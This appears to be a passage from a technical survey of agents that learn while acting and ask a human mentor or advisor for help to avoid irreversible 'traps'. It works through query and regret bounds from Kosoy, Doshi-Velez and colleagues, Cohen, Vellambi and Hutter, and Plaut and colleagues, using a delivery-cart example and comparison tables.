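The first three of these counts do not depend on ε. In the table, a factor of 1/ε or 1/ε² usually means that the learner cannot choose the state, does not know the dynamics, or faces an expert whose answers are random. A Bayesian learner with a known world and a Boltzmann-rational expert has only the random answers to deal with.

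The targets also differ. A learner that matches the expert's return is near-optimal only if the expert is. The delivery cart's expert makes mistakes and has an expected regret of 0.38. A learner that copies this behaviour perfectly has the same regret, however many demonstrations it sees. A learner with a model of the expert's mistakes can do better than the expert, as the cart's learner does after its twelve questions.

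## Asking the expert while already acting

Most of the learners described so far finish querying the expert before their actions start to count. Many agents must instead earn reward and query the expert in the same run, so their mistakes while learning add to the regret, and some of those mistakes are irreversible.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent steers a delivery cart that comes to the same junction every day. One turn is safe, earns 1 and brings the cart back the next day. The other leads over a rotten bridge, which collapses, and the cart never earns anything again. The agent has no information about which turn is safe. If it turns left on the first day with probability p, the cart falls with probability 1 − p in the world where left is safe, and with probability p in the world where right is safe. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so the expected regret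 over T days is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that an agent exploring alone cannot keep regret low in both, and calls the state after the fall a trap.

According to Kosoy, theorists usually get around the problem by assuming that the world has no traps or by dividing the run into episodes. In some episodic work, the world resets after each episode. In other work, the agent is compared only with the best policy from its current state, so a cart at the bottom of the river adds no further regret. Kosoy points out that methods with low regret in this second sense across a broad enough class of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter.

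An expert who avoids traps can help the agent even without being good at anything else. If the agent driving the cart knows that the expert never takes the bridge, it can let the expert steer on the first day, and one answer is enough. The agent still has to decide when to ask.

### Asking when the expected loss is too high

The rule from Doshi-Velez and colleagues compares the expected loss with k, the penalty for a query. They designed it for an agent that learns while it acts. The agent doesn't know the transitions or the reward, and it sees its state only through noisy observations. It keeps a sample of complete models of the world and averages over them how much long-run value each action would lose. This average includes the full loss from a trap, so a 1% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 1. The expert knows the world, has seen the same history and names the best action, which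 the agent then takes.

The agent estimates the risk from samples, and on each step the estimate may be badly wrong with probability δ. The proof assumes the worst in that case, which is that the agent earns the lowest reward R_min for ever. The agent's expected value is then at least

w (V* − k/(1 − γ)) + (1 − w) R_min/(1 − γ), where w = (1 − δ)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

Here w is the discounted share of the run before the first failure. (The theorem defines δ as the probability of a good action, but the proof works only if δ is the probability of a bad one.) With δ = 0.01, w is 0.91 for γ = 0.9, 0.50 for γ = 0.99 and 0.09 for γ = 0.999, so a fixed risk per step gives little protection over a long run. The tolerated loss k has the same weakness. A cart that reaches 100 different junctions and accepts a 1% chance of disaster at each will have a disaster with probability 0.63.

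The number of queries is finite. The agent asks only when its models disagree, so each answer from a perfect expert rules out at least one model, and an agent that starts with M models makes at most M − 1 queries. If the models vary continuously, the cost k limits how finely the agent must tell them apart, because one policy is nearly optimal for a neighbourhood of similar models. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give no figure for this case. The argument also does not cover their experiments, where the agent allowed for a 30% chance of error in each answer and so could not rule out any model.

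In those experiments, on six standard problems with 2 to 26 states, the agent generally earned a fairly steady reward from the start and asked less as it learned. In a simpler test, on a dialogue task with four possible reward levels, agents that could ask had far fewer bad runs than agents that could not, though the median reward hardly differed.

### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent can delegate any step to an advisor, who then acts in its place while the agent watches. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It knows the reward function. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must be "sane", which means two things:

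- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- In every state, the advisor takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than q. (Kosoy writes ε for q.)

The second condition is weak. In a world without traps, an advisor who acts at random is sane, so an agent that always delegated could have high regret. To do better than its advisor, the agent runs the following procedure:

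1. Every so many steps, draw a hypothesis from the current beliefs and plan the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action cannot be fatal, and the agent takes it. If not, delegate.
3. Update the beliefs, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold θ.

When the agent delegates, the hypothesis it drew has probability at least θ and implies that the advisor will take the planned action with probability above q. Some other hypothesis, also with probability at least θ, implies that the advisor will never take that action. Kosoy shows that the advisor's choice therefore gives the agent at least θ ln(1 + q(1 − q)^(1/q − 1)) nats of information, which is about θq/e when q is small. Dividing the initial entropy, ln N, by this gain limits the expected number of delegations to order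 ln N/(θq).

With N = 100, q = 0.1 and θ = 0.001, this limit is about 121,000. Like the 1/δ bound, it is loose because it uses the gain from a hypothesis that the agent has almost discarded. A larger θ lowers the limit but makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis. The probability of that is at most (N − 1)θ, or 9.9% here. If it happens, the agent has no guarantee of safety and no limit on its delegations, so the theorem bounds the number of delegations only with high probability.

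Kosoy balances these effects by letting θ shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). As a share of the largest possible total reward, the regret in any one of the N worlds is then at most

C [N⁶ ln N (1/q + |A|)(t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where C is an unspecified constant and t measures how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost. Doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the bound, while halving q raises it by at most 19%. If the effective length of the run, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the number of delegations grows tenfold and the bound on regret falls to a tenth.

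The guarantee becomes useful only for extremely long runs. With ten hypotheses, four actions, q = 0.1, t = 9 and C = 1, the agent needs an effective run of about 3.2 trillion steps before the bound falls to 10% of the possible reward.

### When the agent does not know the reward either

An earlier version, Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), covers an agent that knows neither the world nor the reward and an advisor that knows both. Here t is the effective length of the run, and values are scaled so that the largest possible total is 1. A Boltzmann-rational advisor is good enough if its coefficient β on this scale grows faster than t^(2/3).

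This is a weaker requirement than it may seem, because one step's reward is worth about 1/t on the new scale, so an expert with a fixed coefficient per unit of reward, like the cart's, has a scaled β proportional to t. Suppose an advisor exactly at the borderline, with t = 1,000,000 and β = 10,000, chooses among three actions. The first is a trap, the second earns nothing and the third earns 1 per step. The advisor almost never takes the trap, whose odds are about e^(−10,000) to 1, but is only about 1% more likely to choose the third action than the second. Acting alone, the advisor would earn about half the possible reward. An agent that watches the advisor can work out which action it slightly prefers and then take that action every time. This is the earlier two-action problem with β × gap = 0.01, so 95% confidence takes about 53,000 delegations, or 5% of the run.

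The power 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the agent delegates whenever its best action has an expected loss above ℓ. Acting alone for about t steps then costs up to tℓ. Each delegation yields information of order (βℓ)², so the agent delegates about 1/(βℓ)² times, and each time the advisor's imperfect choice loses about 1/β. The total is

tℓ + 1/(β³ℓ²)

The two terms are equal when ℓ = 1/(β t^(1/3)), and each is then t^(2/3)/β. Their total approaches zero over long runs only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). The agent delegates about t^(2/3) times.

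The theorem holds for any countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one, but it gives no explicit rate in terms of the number of hypotheses. It also allows for events that corrupt the advisor, such as someone tampering with the channel between advisor and agent, if the advisor is extremely averse to letting them happen. Even when the advisor is unsure about the world, the agent learns to do about as well as anyone could with the advisor's beliefs, provided the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated.

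### Handing control to a human in proportion to expected information

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, design an agent that decides at random, before each episode, whether to hand over to a human mentor. The handover probability in episode i is

pᵢ = min(1, η × IGᵢ)

where η is a constant that the designer sets, and IGᵢ is the information that the agent expects to gain if the mentor controls the whole episode. This includes information about the world and about the mentor's policy. When the agent keeps control, it follows the best plan for its single most probable model. It observes its rewards. The prior must have finite entropy and give the true world and the mentor's true policy positive probability, a condition that makes the agent far too demanding to build.

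The theorem limits the squares of the handover probabilities:

E[Σ pᵢ²] is finite, summed over all episodes i

The mentor takes control with probability pᵢ, so an episode yields on average at least pᵢ × IGᵢ nats of information. Since IGᵢ is at least pᵢ/η, this is at least pᵢ²/η. The total yield cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, so under the agent's own beliefs the expected sum of pᵢ² is at most η times that entropy. To get a bound for the true world, the proof divides by the joint prior probability of the true world and true mentor, so a probability of one in a million makes the bound a million times larger.

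Prior entropy therefore does not limit the expected number of handovers, which is the sum of the pᵢ themselves. If pᵢ = 1/i, the squares add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of handovers passes 14 by the millionth episode and grows without limit. If the expected sum of squares is at most B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the agent hands over at most √(nB) times on average in n episodes. With B = 10, the limit is 316 handovers in 10,000 episodes and 3,162 in a million.

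The total number of handovers can be infinite because the agent slows its own learning. Suppose that in the two-action example, β × gap = 1 and the agent's only evidence is the mentor's choices. Each extra point of lead cuts the expected information to just over a third, so the wait for the next handover becomes nearly three times as long. The handovers never stop, but running ten times as many episodes adds only about five.

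An earlier paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), remarks that the theorem essentially makes pᵢ shrink faster than 1/√i. This does not follow, because pᵢ could be 1/j in episode 2^j, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and zero in all other episodes. The squares would have a finite sum, but in episode 1,048,576 (j = 20) the probability would be 0.05, about 50 times 1/√i.

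Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much per episode as the mentor would. They present the limit on handovers as one solution to safe exploration where mistakes may be permanent. Exploration is as safe as the mentor, but the agent can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own best guess. Suppose that at the rotten bridge η = 0.5, and the agent gives even odds to each turn being the safe one and to each being the mentor's choice. A handover is then worth 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats. The agent hands over with probability 0.69 and otherwise guesses, so it has a 15% chance of falling on the first day. The comparison with the mentor does not count this loss because it starts both from the agent's current situation. A large enough η would make the agent certain to ask here.

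### Asking about unfamiliar situations

The approaches so far need a list of possible worlds, but *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action and has it carried out. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus its own.

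The agent relies on local generalisation to learn about inputs it has not asked about. This requires the mentor's action for a similar input x′ to be nearly as safe at x as the mentor's action for x. The difference in safety can be at most L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds with a query falls to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. For example, the inputs between 0 and 1 could be divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own unrelated safe action. If L = 1, the wrong action has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the middle of a section, and the risk falls to zero at the edges. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. It acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so it survives with a probability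 of about 0.00001, while the mentor always survives.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal. To limit how many mistakes it makes, the agent asks the mentor at random moments and follows policies in the class that have agreed with the mentor so far. To limit how much harm each mistake can do, it also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the action the agent now proposes.

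With one-dimensional inputs and T = 1,000,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 0.01. In n dimensions, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In a million rounds, that is about 100,000 queries for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10. With n = 10, the agent would still query the expert in about half of the rounds if there were over a trillion.

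In this model, the agent's actions may influence which inputs come next, but the regret compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so regret does not include the harm an action does by leading to worse inputs later. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could achieve the same in a Markov decision process, where it must also earn reward and gets only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) answers that it can, giving an algorithm for processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states whose regret and number of queries both grow more slowly than the length of the run. An agent that falls into a trap early can lose a fixed share of the run's reward, so the probability of such a fall must shrink towards zero as runs get longer.

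### A falling rate and a finite total

An agent that already knows how its world works can often learn from the expert before it acts. For example, the expert can tell the cart what to do at the bridge before it gets there. The PAC criterion still leaves a chance δ of a serious error, and if the error lasts for the whole run, δ must shrink as the run gets longer. In the two-action example, a learner that repeats its choice T times needs δ to be about 1/T to keep its expected loss near that of a single wrong step. This takes about 30 queries for a million steps and 61 for a trillion.

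The next table compares how the bounds grow when a run lengthens from a million steps to a trillion. For the handover to a human, each step is an episode.

| Approach | Growth with length T | Queries multiply by | Share of steps with a query falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking first, in the two-action example | ln T | 2 | 500,000 |
| Asking when expected loss is too high, perfect expert | Fixed limit | 1 | 1,000,000 |
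| Delegation, known reward | T^(1/4) | 32 | 32,000 |
| Handover by expected information | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delegation, unknown reward | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, one dimension | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 10 |

The agent becomes more self-sufficient in every row, but only the first two let the expert leave for good after a number of queries that hardly depends on the run. Kosoy's total is finite for any fixed discount factor, but the designer must choose the discount factor in advance and set the algorithm's parameters to match. If the query rate falls but the total isn't finite, someone has to stay on call for as long as the agent runs. Cohen and colleagues note that one person could serve more and more agents. They also note that the operators could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied, but would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

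The queries also differ in how much of the advisor's time they take, from one step for a delegation to a whole episode for a handover. An expert who answers before the agent acts can be wrong without causing immediate harm, but an advisor in control of the cart can drive it onto the bridge.

### When a question can end the game

The four approaches assume that the agent can always ask and that the expert can always answer. Kosoy has also posed an abstract game in which neither is certain. A user has beliefs about the world, which the agent does not know, but it has a prior over what they might be. In each round, the agent can take an action, which earns a reward between 0 and 1 and ends the game. Or it can ask a query with an annotation attached, such as an explanation in plain words. Each query stands for a quantity that depends on the world, and asking it has one of three results:

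| Kind of query | Result |
|---|---|
| Good | The agent learns the expected value of the quantity under the user's beliefs |
| Bad | The agent learns no number and the game goes on |
| Ugly | The game ends with zero reward |

The same query may be good with one annotation and ugly with another. The task is to find assumptions under which the agent makes few queries and still earns nearly as much reward, judged by the user's beliefs, as it would if it knew those beliefs. Kosoy also asks for lower bounds, and suggests starting with bounds that depend on the numbers of actions, queries and hypotheses before looking for finer measures of difficulty.

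Such a bound must account for how dangerous the queries are as well as how much they reveal. Suppose one of two actions earns 1, the other earns 0, and a single answer would identify the better one. Each query is good with probability 0.2, bad with probability 0.79 and ugly with probability 0.01. Acting at once earns 0.5 on average. Asking until a query is good or ugly takes about 4.8 queries on average and earns 0.2/0.21 ≈ 0.95. The remaining 0.05 is regret that no strategy can avoid.

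Dividing the prior's entropy by the information gained per query gives a first general bound. Suppose that, until the agent is ready to act, it always has a query that yields at least c nats of information on average and is ugly with probability at most u. If the prior has entropy H₀, the agent asks at most H₀/c queries on average, and the probability that any of them ends the game is at most uH₀/c. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, c = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the bounds are about 14 queries and a 1.4% risk. The hard part is finding realistic conditions on queries and annotations under which such a query always exists.
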